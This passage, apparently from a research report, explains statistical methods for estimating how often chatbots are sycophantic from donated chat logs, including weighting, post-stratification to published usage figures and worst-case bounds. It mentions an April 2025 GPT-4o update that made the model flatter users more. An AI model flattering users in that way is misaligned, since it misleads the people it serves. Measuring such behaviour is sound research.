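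In practice the signal is weak. With 1,000 donations, the margin of error on B's share is about 3 points, so selection ratios from about 1 to about 8 would fit the data. The method would also give misleading results if B differed in another way that affected donation, such as by being faster or more accurate.

### Reference samples and classifiers

If nobody has surveyed the non-donors, researchers can compare the self-selected sample with a reference sample, ideally a random one from the target population. The reference sample must record the same variables, such as topic, length and the user's level of activity, but it doesn't need sycophancy labels, so a company could supply one without releasing the text of any conversation. None of the public collections described earlier is a random sample of a commercial chatbot's traffic.

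The researcher pools the two samples and trains a classifier to estimate, from the recorded variables, which sample a conversation came from. Let *N*(*x*) be the number of conversations of kind *x* in the population, π(*x*) their chance of entering the self-selected sample, and *r* their chance of entering the reference sample. On average, the pool contains *N*(*x*)π(*x*) conversations of this kind from the self-selected sample and *N*(*x*)*r* from the reference sample. For a conversation of kind *x*, then,

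odds of coming from the self-selected sample = *N*(*x*)π(*x*) / *N*(*x*)*r* = π(*x*) / *r*

The unknown *N*(*x*) no longer appears. In a simple random reference sample, *r* is the same for every conversation and cancels in the ratio estimator, so each weight is one over the classifier's odds.

In the example of heavy and light users, suppose there is also a random reference sample of 1,000 conversations, 100 from heavy users and 900 from light users. The donated pool has 500 conversations from each group, so the odds that a conversation comes from the pool rather than the reference sample are 500 to 100, or 5, for heavy users and 500 to 900, or 0.56, for light users. The weights are the inverses of these odds, 0.2 and 1.8. They are in the same proportion as 20 and 180, so the estimate is again 12%.

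An easy mistake is to use the classifier's probability instead of its odds. The probabilities are 500/600 for heavy users and 500/1,400 for light users, so the weights would be 1.2 and 2.8 and the estimate would be 16%, which corrects only half of the selection bias. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the pooled probability as the inclusion probability, a shortcut that failed in every setting they simulated.

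Some reference samples deliberately include certain groups more often, as Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot sample did with heavy users. In that case *r* varies, and the inclusion probability is proportional to the odds multiplied by *r*(*x*). The statistician Elliott derives this formula from Bayes' rule for samples that cover a small part of the population. The approach treats volunteers as if a random process with unknown probabilities had picked them, and Elliott and Valliant (2017) call it quasi-randomization in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*. The resulting weights are called pseudo-weights because they imitate those of a designed survey.

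Wang, Valliant and Li (2020), in *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference*, build the correction into the classifier by first weighting the reference sample up to the size of the population. In the example, each reference conversation would stand for 100, so the classifier would compare 500 donated conversations of heavy users with 10,000 in the population. The odds are then 1 to 20, which is the inclusion probability, and ordinary survey software can fit the classifier. They developed the method with volunteer health studies in mind, such as UK Biobank, whose members had an estimated death rate only half that of the UK population.

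Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting*, use gradient boosting instead of logistic regression. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It can pick up combinations of variables that the researcher did not think to include, and it beat logistic regression in their simulations, particularly when the true selection process was complicated. They tune the classifier to make the weighted samples match as closely as possible on the recorded variables, rather than to tell the samples apart.

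This choice matters for chat logs because a classifier that reads the messages, as Suh and Chang's did, may separate two collections by differences in phrasing unrelated to sycophancy. The better it separates them, the more extreme the weights become. No classifier can make up for a poor reference sample. If a researcher used WildChat as the reference, the reweighted donated conversations would overrepresent fiction, as WildChat does.

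Outsiders often have only published totals. They may know that heavy users account for 10% of conversations and that 12% of conversations are about relationships, but not how many are both. In a population of 100,000, the number could be anything from 0 to 10,000. Without it, the researcher can't calculate these conversations' inclusion probability by dividing the number sampled by the number in the population. The researcher has to make a further assumption, such as that the two characteristics affect inclusion independently. Elliott says that estimation without a reference survey typically takes "heroic assumptions". Another option is calibration, which *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (2020) describes as estimating the weights directly. The researcher looks for weights that reproduce the known totals and, in one version, are as close to equal as those totals allow.

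### Doubly robust estimation

A researcher with a reference sample can also do without inclusion probabilities and model sycophancy instead. This means learning from the labelled sample how often each kind of conversation is sycophantic, predicting a rate for every conversation in the reference sample, and averaging the predictions. It works if the model of sycophancy is right, just as weighting works if the model of selection is right. Chen and colleagues combine the two:

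estimate = average of *m*(*x*) in the reference sample + weighted average of (*y* − *m*(*x*)) in the self-selected sample

Here *m*(*x*) is the predicted chance that a conversation of kind *x* is sycophantic. The last term corrects for errors in these predictions, measured on the labelled conversations with the same weights as before.

Suppose that in the heavy-user example the model of sycophancy is poor and predicts 20% for everybody. Heavy users' conversations are sycophantic 10 points more often than predicted, and light users' 10 points less often. With weights that give the groups their true shares of 10% and 90%, the average miss is 1 − 9 = −8 points, so the estimate is 20 − 8 = 12%.

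Now suppose the predictions are right, at 30% and 10%, but the researcher mistakenly weights all conversations equally. The average prediction in the reference sample is 12%. The predictions are correct on average within each group, so the last term is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is still 12%. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because the estimate is right if either model is correct. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 20%, the same as the raw rate.

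In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the method did well when both models were correct and when either one was wrong, but they did not test it with both wrong. A good model of sycophancy also usually makes the estimate more precise. However, the method still requires ignorable selection. Liu, Yuan and colleagues point out that double robustness is lost when inclusion depends on the outcome, because the correct predictions then depend on the selection process too. In the running example, the estimate would still be 16.1% even if both models described the donated conversations perfectly by topic.

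### Unequal weights and trimming

Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few conversations end up counting for a lot. A common measure of the loss is Kish's effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For the 1,000 conversations with weights of 20 and 180, the effective sample size is 100,000² / 16,400,000, or about 610. The margin of error around the 12% estimate is roughly 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a simple random sample of 1,000. The formula is a rule of thumb that treats the weights as unrelated to sycophancy.

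The method also ignores that people donate conversations in batches. Chen and colleagues assume that, given the recorded variables, units enter the sample independently of one another, which is untrue when one person donates a whole history. The 237 Character.AI donors supplied 4,664 chat sessions, about 20 each. If one person's sessions tend to resemble each other, the logs carry less information than 4,664 sessions from different people would, and researchers should calculate the margin of error by donor.

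Kish's effective sample size also doesn't account for bias. In the running example, it is about 630 after weighting by topic. Meng's version includes the remaining bias of 7 points, and by that measure the same weighted sample is only as accurate as a random sample of about 16 conversations.

The loss of precision can be much worse when some kinds of conversation rarely enter the sample. Suppose that one-time users account for 20,000 of the 100,000 conversations but donated only ten of the 1,000. Each of those ten gets a weight of 2,000, compared with about 81 for the other 990, and Kish's effective sample size falls to 215. If the judge mislabels just one of the ten, the estimated rate moves by 2 percentage points. A small error in a tiny inclusion probability can also shift the estimate substantially, because halving the probability doubles the weight.

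Researchers often respond by capping the largest weights, which is called trimming. A cap of 500 would raise the effective sample size to about 806, but one-time users would then count for 6% of the estimate instead of the 20% they should. If the true rates are 30% for one-time users and 10% for everyone else, the true overall rate is 14% and the trimmed estimate centres on 11.2%. The typical error is about 3 points with or without the cap, but the cap changes its main source from chance to bias. The usual margin of error reflects only chance, so it makes the trimmed estimate look more accurate than it is. Reporting the estimate under several caps would show readers how much it depends on the cap chosen.

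### Conversations that never enter the sample

A group with no conversations in the sample gets no weight, however large it is in the population. Chen and colleagues note that their method does not cover units that are certain to be left out, but do not pursue the problem. This problem is common in chat logs, because users delete some conversations and collectors filter out others, such as the toxic ones in WildChat-4.8M.

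The usual diagnostics may not show that a group is missing from the donations. If no light user in the example had donated, all 1,000 donated conversations would have come from heavy users. Every weight would be 10, Kish's effective sample size would be 1,000, the maximum possible, and the estimated rate would be 30% when the true rate is 12%. A reference sample would reveal the problem because it would contain 900 conversations from light users, who are absent from the donations. The researcher could then narrow the target population and report 30% as the rate for heavy users only.

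## Post-stratification to published usage statistics

Outsiders rarely have a reference sample, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on what people use their chatbots for. If 12% of a company's conversations are about relationships but half of a donated sample is, a researcher can reduce the weight of the relationship conversations until they count for 12%. This is called post-stratification: sorting a sample into groups after collecting it, then weighting each group to match its known share of the population.

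### The post-stratified estimator

The researcher multiplies each group's rate in the sample by the group's share of the population and adds up the results:

estimated rate = sum over groups of (population share × sample rate)

In the running example, relationship conversations make up 12% of the population and have a sycophancy rate of 40% in the sample. Other guidance makes up 88% and has a rate of 12.8%. The post-stratified estimate is 0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 12.8%, or 16.1%. The raw rate was 26.4% and the true rate is 9.0%, so post-stratification removes about 60% of the error, as weighting by topic did.

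The two methods agree because post-stratification is inverse-propensity weighting with one inclusion probability per group. In practice, post-stratification needs only the published shares, while a classifier needs a reference sample of individual conversations.

The remaining error is the sum over groups of population share × (sample rate − true rate). Relationship conversations contribute 0.12 × 15 points, or 1.8 points, and other guidance contributes 0.88 × 6 points, or 5.3 points. All of this error comes from selection within groups, because donors are more likely to donate sycophantic conversations whatever the topic, so better topic figures would not reduce it. Other guidance accounts for three quarters of the error, even though its sample rate is lower, because that group is much larger.

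Splitting the "other guidance" category into health, careers and money would help if donors favoured one of those subjects and the chatbot was more sycophantic there, but not if donors preferred to donate flattering conversations whatever the subject.

Matching topic shares can make an estimate worse. Suppose donors still favour relationship conversations, but embarrassment makes them half as likely to donate a sycophantic conversation as a non-sycophantic one on the same topic. The sample rates are then 14.3% for relationships and 3.5% for the rest. The raw rate is 8.9%, which is almost right because the excess of relationship conversations offsets the missing sycophantic ones. Matching the topic share corrects only the excess of relationship conversations, so the estimate falls to 4.8%.

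### Raking to several separate totals

Companies often publish one breakdown by topic and another by type of user without showing how the two combine. Raking reweights the sample to match each breakdown in turn, repeating until the weighted sample matches all of them.

Suppose a researcher knows that heavy users account for 10% of the guidance conversations in the running example, but not how many of their conversations are about relationships. Heavy users donated half of the 1,000 conversations in the sample. The table shows each group's weight at each stage, out of 1,000.

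| | Donated | After matching topic | After then matching activity | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships, heavy users | 200 | 48 | 8 | 6 |
| Relationships, light users | 300 | 72 | 153 | 114 |
| Other guidance, heavy users | 300 | 528 | 92 | 94 |
| Other guidance, light users | 200 | 352 | 747 | 786 |

Matching the topic targets brings the relationships topic to its target of 120, but the weighted total for heavy users is then 576 instead of 100. Correcting the heavy-user total raises relationships to 161. A second cycle of both adjustments brings every total to within 0.02 percentage points of its target.

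Raking fills in the missing combinations by keeping the association between topic and activity found in the sample. Heavy users' relationship conversations could make up anywhere from 0 to 10% of the population, and the raking estimate is 0.6%. An error in this share biases the sycophancy estimate only if the effect of topic on sycophancy depends on activity. If the true share is 5%, and these conversations are sycophantic 20 points more often than the separate effects of topic and activity would suggest, the sycophancy estimate would be off by about 0.9 points.

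If heavy and light users have the same rates within each topic, matching on activity leaves the estimate at 16.1% but makes it less precise, because Kish's effective sample size falls from about 630 to about 320.

### Multilevel regression for thin groups

Nine guidance topics, two levels of activity and five languages make 90 groups, so a sample of 1,000 conversations averages about 11 per group. The observed rate in a group that small is mostly chance, and an empty group has no observed rate. Pollsters handle this problem using multilevel regression with post-stratification. They first model the rate in every group, using data from similar groups to inform the estimates for small ones, and then multiply the modelled rates by the population shares as before.

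In a simplified version, the modelled rate for a group is

*b* × the group's own rate + (1 − *b*) × the rate expected for such a group

with *b* = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²). Here *n* is the number of sampled conversations in the group, σ² is the variance of single conversations within a group, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. If the expected rate is 15% and true rates typically differ from it by 8 points, σ²/τ² is about 20. A group with three sycophantic conversations out of eight has a raw rate of 37.5%, a *b* of 0.29 and a modelled rate of 21%. With 75 out of 200, the raw rate is the same, but *b* is 0.91 and the modelled rate is about 35%.

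A full model usually predicts each group's expected rate from its characteristics on the log-odds scale. The estimate for French conversations about parenting would draw on data from parenting conversations in other languages and French conversations on other subjects. The second step requires a population share for every combination of characteristics. Companies seldom publish these shares, so a researcher may have to approximate them by raking.

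The model will produce a figure for an empty group, but that figure is a guess. If nobody had donated a conversation about spirituality, where Anthropic found a rate of 38%, a model that estimated 15% would understate the rate by more than half. The model also doesn't correct for selection within groups, because it is fitted to the donated conversations. In the running example, it would smooth rates that are already too high.

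### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations without its staff reading individual chats. A language model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries into clusters, and the model names and describes each cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or users, so that nobody can be identified from an unusual topic.

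Dropping clusters is a sensible way to protect users, but it leaves gaps in the population shares. If the dropped clusters hold 10% of conversations and the published shares cover only the rest, a topic with a true share of 12% will appear as 13.3%. Rare subjects may also have unusual rates of sycophancy. If 5% of conversations fall in dropped clusters and 30% of those are sycophantic, compared with 8% elsewhere, the true rate is 9.1%, but an estimate built from the visible clusters would be 8%. Clusters are also awkward to use as groups because Clio forms them from the conversations it is given, so a new run can divide the same subject differently. An outsider would have to write a definition for each published cluster and sort the sample by those definitions.

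The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of data releases on the use of Claude. The *Data Documentation* for one release describes counts and percentages for Claude.ai from 13 to 20 November 2025, by place and category. Much of the Index sorts conversations by occupational task, using O*NET, a catalogue of job activities. These categories are better suited to studying work than sycophancy, because a person who asks whether to leave a partner, for example, is not doing an occupational task. Chatterji and colleagues note that an early Anthropic study, by Handa and colleagues, included only queries that might involve such a task.

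Chatterji and colleagues drew one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled ChatGPT conversations. They used a language model to sort the messages into 24 categories, then grouped the categories into seven broad topics. Of the 24 categories, "relationships and personal reflection" is the closest match to Anthropic's relationship topic, and it contains 1.9% of messages.

OpenAI now updates such figures through a data series called Signals. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The licence allows anyone to reuse and adapt the data (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *Download data and methodology*, 2026). In the first version, OpenAI used 100,000 messages a month and added random noise to protect privacy. Before the noise is counted, a worldwide share of 7.5% has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Imprecision is therefore a minor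 problem, except in breakdowns by US state, which use far fewer messages.

The first version of Signals gave topics by work status, age group, US state and whether users' first names were typically masculine or feminine. It gave the type of request by work status but not by topic, so a researcher who wanted to match topic and type of request together would have to rake. It reported only the seven broad topics. Relationships share the "self-expression" group with greetings and role play, which is a serious problem for estimating sycophancy. If a quarter of self-expression conversations in the population are about relationships, with a sycophancy rate of 25%, and the rest have a rate of 1%, the group's true rate is 7%. A sample in which three quarters of self-expression conversations are about relationships would give 19%, and matching the overall share of self-expression would not correct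 the error.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Products | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's guidance study | Conversations, filtered for unique users | March and April 2026 | claude.ai | Topic shares cover only personal guidance |
| Economic Index, one release | Conversations by place and category | 13 to 20 November 2025 | Claude.ai | Places and categories with too few conversations |
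| *How People Use ChatGPT* | One message per sampled conversation | 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 | Free, Plus and Pro plans | Business, enterprise and education plans; under-18s; logged-out users; deleted chats; banned or deactivated accounts; people who opted out of model training |
| Signals | Messages | July 2024 to September 2026 | Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | Enterprise use; the coding product Codex; accounts without a declared age of at least 18 |

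OpenAI's figures exclude logged-out chats and chats from employers' accounts, so an estimate matched to them can describe only the remaining conversations. Donors may still hand over chats of the excluded kinds, in which case the matched sample will include conversations that the figures don't cover.

### Sycophancy in OpenAI's system cards

Outsiders could check their estimates against a published sycophancy rate for ChatGPT. OpenAI has measured one, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report issued with the model, gives only the relative change. In early tests on a random sample of replies from real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paying users. A 69% fall could be from 10% to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%.

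The card also lists sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the newer model. These scores come from a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic but could elicit a bad response, so they are not rates in everyday use either.

Relative changes are still useful to outsiders, because a self-selected sample can reproduce them even when its level is wrong. By the selection-odds formula, a constant selection ratio multiplies the odds before and after a model change by the same factor, which cancels when a researcher divides one by the other. Suppose the true rate falls by 69%, from 9% to 2.8%, and users are always twice as likely to share sycophantic conversations. The sample rate then falls by 67%, from 16.5% to 5.4%. The sample can misstate the change if sharing habits shift at the same time. For example, people may well have become more eager to share examples of flattery after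 the public complaints about GPT-4o in 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns would be flagged as potentially breaking the harassment policy, before other safeguards act. To get this figure, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that some of its estimates have significant biases. One could use the same procedure to estimate how often a chatbot is sycophantic, though the same warnings would apply and the judge's mistakes would affect the result.

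### Australian WildChat compared with ChatGPT worldwide

The published shares also show how much a public collection differs from ordinary use. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) labelled the 37,845 conversations from Australia in WildChat-4.8M with categories from OpenAI's usage study and compared the results with the worldwide Signals figures.

| | Australian WildChat | ChatGPT worldwide (Signals) |
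|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing (the user wants a task performed) | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking (the user wants information or advice) | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing (neither) | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Differences this large could change a sycophancy estimate substantially. If the sycophancy rate were, to use invented figures, 10% for asking, 2% for doing and 5% for expressing, the raw rate in the Australian conversations would be 3.5%. Reweighting them to match the worldwide shares would raise it to 5.9%, because requests for information or advice would count three times as much.

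The gaps don't measure the effect of self-selection alone, because they compare Australia with the whole world. Ma and colleagues also labelled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries. The work-related share was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. The British share is less than 4 points above the worldwide Signals figure, while the Australian share is 24 points above it.

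It is not even certain that the sample is Australian. About 39% of the conversations were not in English, including 11.3% in Persian and 3.1% in Yoruba. Ma and colleagues think the range of languages reflects Australia's multilingual population. But 3.1% is a high share for Yoruba in Australia, and a few heavy users, or people connecting through Australian servers, could also explain it.

The datasets also cover different periods, with WildChat-4.8M starting in April 2023, almost 15 months before Signals. In the Australian conversations, self-expression generally stayed below 10% through most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. The pooled 16.7% therefore averages long periods with little gap and a few months with a very large one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people broadened their use as they got to know the chatbot. The rise could also reflect a change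 in who was using the site, including more automated use, since Hicke and Tomlinson found templated prompts in WildChat's later months.

The work-related share of ordinary ChatGPT use also changed over time. Chatterji and colleagues put it at 47% in June 2024 and 27% a year later, so the size of the gap depends on the months chosen. Ma and colleagues say the comparison is descriptive and not controlled. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced figures for individual countries, so a researcher could now make a better comparison between Australian conversations and Australian ChatGPT use, month by month where the data allow.

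### Choosing the variables to match

A variable is worth matching if it is related both to sycophancy and to inclusion. For a variable with two groups, and no selection on sycophancy within them, the error from leaving it unmatched is

(sample share − population share) × difference between the groups' sycophancy rates

In the running example, conversations about relationships make up 50% of the sample but 12% of the population, and their true rate of sycophancy is 18.2 points higher than the rate for other guidance. The difference in shares, 0.38, times 18.2 gives an error of 6.9 points. The error would be zero if the shares matched or the two rates were equal. For example, people may share far more English conversations than others, but reweighting by language will not correct the estimate if the chatbot is equally sycophantic in every language.

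User pushback is a promising variable to reweight on, since the sycophancy rate in Anthropic's guidance study was 18% with pushback and 9% without, and people may like to share their arguments with a chatbot. Suppose pushback occurs in 16% of conversations and users are three times as likely to share those conversations. Conversations with pushback would make up 36% of the sample, which would overstate the sycophancy rate by 0.20 × 9, or about 1.8 percentage points. Reweighting the sample to 16% pushback would remove this error.

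A prevalence estimate can be adjusted for pushback even when the pushback comes after the sycophantic reply, because the aim is to describe a population. If 16% of the population's conversations contain pushback but 36% of the sample's do, the sample is unrepresentative whichever came first. The researcher only has to label pushback in the same way as the company that published the population share. In causal research, adjusting for something that happens after the event under study is usually a mistake. For example, a study of whether a flattering first reply leads to later sycophancy should not hold pushback constant, because pushback may be one of the steps in between.

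Matching on pushback barely corrects the estimate if users share conversations because of the flattery. With the same shares and rates, the true rate is 10.4%. If sycophantic conversations were twice as likely to be shared, the raw rate would be 18.9%, and matching would lower it only to 18.8%.

What companies publish also limits the choice. For Claude's guidance conversations, Anthropic reports pushback separately for relationships and the other domains, so an outsider can estimate approximate shares for all four combinations of topic and pushback. The first version of Signals had nothing comparable for ChatGPT, and no shares by conversation length or model version. It did separate asking, doing and expressing, which may be useful because a request for an opinion gives a chatbot more opportunity to flatter than a request for a translation.

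### Categories, labels and units

Population shares only help if the sample and the population use the same categories. Ma and colleagues describe work-related requests as including academic and technical ones, whereas OpenAI tells its classifier to look for work or employment. If the labelling followed the broader description, a student's essay may have counted as work in WildChat but not in Signals, which would widen the gap between their work shares.

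OpenAI's labels are uncertain. Chatterji and colleagues checked them on 149 WildChat messages using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the labeling model and the most common human label was 0.83 for whether a message was work-related, but 0.56 for its topic. Human annotators agreed with each other even less about topics, at 0.47. The model used the self-expression label less often than the annotators did, and the practical guidance label more often.

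Using the same classifier for the sample and the population avoids part of this problem, because the groups then mean the same thing in both, but it does not restore the full correction. Suppose a classifier puts a fifth of the running example's relationship conversations under other guidance, in both the sample and the population. The labelled relationship share of the population is then 9.6%, and the misplaced conversations raise the sample rate for other guidance to 17.3%. The post-stratified estimate is 19.5%, compared with 16.1% with perfect labels, and the share of the error removed falls from about 60% to 40%.

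Researchers outside OpenAI can approximate its procedure because the company publishes its prompts. They would draw one user message at random from each conversation and ask a model to classify that message's topic, with up to ten earlier messages as context. Chatterji and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for this and released their labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so researchers can test their copy of the procedure against those labels before relying on it. Labelling whole conversations would give different topic shares, because the topic can change within a conversation, for example from a spreadsheet to a divorce.

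Shares of messages also differ from shares of conversations, because conversations vary in length. In the Australian data, Ma and colleagues found an average of 2.96 turns for conversations about relationships and personal reflection and 1.35 for translation. If these two topics each made up half of a product's messages, relationships would make up only 31% of its conversations. A researcher can convert message shares to conversation shares by dividing each topic's share of messages by its average length and rescaling to 100%. The lengths should come from the target population, because a self-selected sample may favour long conversations.

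The OpenAI usage figures from Chatterji and colleagues fall between shares of messages and shares of conversations. They draw one message from each sampled conversation, so a long conversation is no more likely to be selected than a short one, and then weight the results by each day's total messages. They call these figures shares of messages, although within a day the figures seem closer to shares of conversations. Other OpenAI figures count people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigns each user the language of most of their messages and shows each language relative to its share in July 2023, so its chart cannot be used to find the share of conversations in any language.

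### Changes over time and between companies

Population shares go out of date. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 24% a year later, according to Chatterji and colleagues, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. OpenAI reported that requests involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages after a new image generator came out in April 2026. The error from using old shares may still be small. If sycophancy rates for work and other conversations differ by 5 percentage points, a work share that is 20 points out of date moves the estimate by 1 point.

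A change in the chatbot can matter more. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) recounts that OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Suppose, with invented rates, that 30% of conversations were sycophantic on three days of that month and 10% on the other 27. With even traffic, the rate for April would be 12%. If people shared so many conversations from those three days that they made up 30% of the sample, the rate in the sample would be 16%. Matching the sample to April's topic shares would not correct this if people asked about the same things as usual, but matching on date would, provided the collection records dates.

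Usage shares from one company are a poor substitute for another's. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concern programming, and they compare this with Anthropic's figure of 33% for work-related Claude conversations. Part of that gap comes from comparing all messages with work-related ones, but it remains large when both figures are limited to work. All technical help, including programming, made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work-related messages in July 2025. Relationship guidance is about 0.7% of Anthropic's filtered sample, while relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The ChatGPT category also includes people simply describing how they feel.

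Post-stratification combines rates from the sample with shares from the population, and both must describe the same product. If a researcher weights donated ChatGPT conversations to Claude's topic shares, the result is roughly the rate ChatGPT would have if its users asked about the same mix of topics as Claude's users. That could be useful for comparing the two chatbots on the same mix of questions, but it is not the prevalence of sycophancy on either product.

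## Worst-case bounds when nothing is known about selection

Weighting and post-stratification both require an assumption about the unlabelled conversations, usually that they resemble the donated ones on the same topic. Without any such assumption, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest rates of sycophancy that fit the data. These worst-case bounds are the simplest example of partial identification, where data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to one value.

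The economist Charles Manski did the most to develop this approach. His *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989) derived bounds for samples in which some outcomes are missing. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), he applied the idea to cause and effect in 1990 and surveyed many ways of narrowing such bounds in 2003.

### Deriving the bounds

Suppose researchers have labelled a share *s* of the conversations in a population, and a share *p* of the labelled ones are sycophantic. (Here *p* is the rate in the sample, not the true rate.) If *q* is the unknown rate among all the other conversations, then

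prevalence = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*

The rate *q* must be between 0 and 1, so prevalence must be between *sp* and *sp* + 1 − *s*. The data fit every value in that range equally well. The width of the range is 1 − *s*, the share of conversations nobody has labelled. Labelling half of the conversations therefore leaves a range 50 percentage points wide, whether that half is a thousand conversations or a million.

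Manski's first version of the paper (1988) illustrates the bounds with a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. The researchers interviewed 137 homeless people in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 78, of whom 24 had a home. The share of the original 137 with a home was therefore between 18% (24 people, if none of the missing 59 had found one) and 61% (83 people, if all of them had).

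The same reasoning works for any quantity with a known minimum and maximum. Suppose a judge scores each person's chats for sycophancy from 1 to 10, and the 21% of people who donated average 4. Giving everyone else a 1 makes the overall average 1.6, and giving everyone else a 10 makes it 8.7. The number of sycophantic replies a person has received has no maximum, so its average has no upper bound. But researchers can bound the share of people who received more than ten, because a share always lies between 0 and 1.

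### Public collections and closed groups

To find *s* for a public collection, a researcher needs the product's total traffic, or at least a lower limit on it. ShareChat contains fewer than 1,430 Claude conversations, while Anthropic's sample shows that claude.ai had at least 1 million conversations in March and April 2026. ShareChat stops in October 2025, but suppose all its Claude conversations came from one equally busy two-month period. They would make up at most 0.14% of the traffic, so the bounds would be more than 99.8 points wide, and wider still if traffic was higher.

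In the running example, 264 of the 1,000 conversations donated from a population of a million are sycophantic, which gives similar bounds of 0.03% and 99.93%. WildChat's conversations took place on the Allen Institute's own site, so *s* is zero for ChatGPT's traffic and the bounds are 0 and 100%.

The bounds are narrower for a closed recruitment frame, meaning a list of people the researchers asked and can count. In the Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 people and received chats from 237 of them. If 47 of those donors (20%, an invented figure) had encountered sycophancy and none of the other 894 people had, the rate for the whole group would be 47 out of 1,131, or 4.2%. If all 894 had, it would be 941 out of 1,131, or 83.2%.

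This range describes the 1,131 people surveyed, not Character.AI's users in general. Most users never received the invitation, and including them in the population would widen the bounds back to almost 0 and 100%.

The upper bound also requires complete chat histories. Zhang and colleagues let donors choose which sessions to share, so the 190 donors without sycophancy in their shared sessions might have encountered it in others. Allowing for that raises the upper bound to 100%. The lower bound stays at 4.2%, because the sycophancy the judge found in shared sessions counts regardless of what the withheld sessions contain.

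### Grouping by topic

Grouping doesn't narrow the bounds, even though post-stratification moved the estimate in the running example from 26.4% to 16.1%. In Manski's homelessness figures, the bounds were 20% and 59% for the 106 men, and 10% and 65% for the 31 women. Averaging these bounds according to the number of men and women gives 18% and 61%, the same as for the whole sample, because the same 59 people are missing whether or not the sample is split by sex.

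In the running example, the researcher knows that 120,000 conversations are about relationships and has labels for 500 of them. It is possible that all of the other 119,500 are sycophantic, or that none are. The sycophancy rate is therefore between 0.2% and 99.7% for relationships, and between 0.01% and 99.95% for other guidance. Averaging these bounds, weighted by topic share, gives the original bounds of 0.03% and 99.93%. The researcher can use topic shares to work out how many unseen conversations belong to each topic, but not how many of those are sycophantic.

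Grouping can still show where the data are most informative. In Manski's example, the range is 39 percentage points wide for men and 55 for women, because the researchers found a larger share of the men.

### Raising the donation rate

Each percentage point increase in the donation rate narrows the bounds by one percentage point. The Character.AI study's donation rate of 21% is fairly typical. *Can't get enough data?* reports that when requests are made at the end of a survey, usually no more than 25% of the people asked donate.

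*Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) shows where potential data donors drop out. The researchers surveyed 1,092 German Facebook users in December 2021 and offered them the equivalent of 2 euros for a further task, which turned out to be donating their Facebook data.

| Step | People | Share of those surveyed | Width of the bounds if all of them had donated |
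|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 1,092 | 100% | 0 points |
| Went on to the further task | 913 | 84% | 16 points |
| Said they were willing to donate | 725 | 66% | 34 points |
| Donated data that could be matched to the survey | 345 | 32% | 68 points |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate among willing people as about a third, and *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* repeats the figure. But the detailed results show that 345 out of 725 willing people succeeded, or 48%. A third is the share of everyone surveyed who donated.

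If 20% of the donors had encountered sycophancy, the bounds for the 1,092 people would be 6% and 75%. If everyone willing to donate had managed to, and the rate among donors had stayed at 20%, the bounds would be 13% and 47%. Making donation easier might therefore halve the width of the bounds, even if no more people became willing to donate. Of the 41 people who explained why they had not completed the donation, 83% reported a technical problem, but hundreds of others gave no explanation.

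Researchers who ask for chat histories will probably get more refusals than Keusch and colleagues did. That study requested only login times and the topics that Facebook had linked to each user, which were chosen to avoid personal information. Everyone on the panel had already agreed to let researchers track at least one of their devices, so Keusch and colleagues regard the willingness they found as an upper limit for the general population. Completion also varies between platforms. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* cites a 2026 study by Wedel and colleagues in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.

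Keusch and colleagues found no difference between donors and non-donors in how often they used Facebook. A similar finding for a chatbot would give some support to the assumption that selection is ignorable, but it would not narrow the worst-case bounds, which allow for any rate of sycophancy among non-donors.

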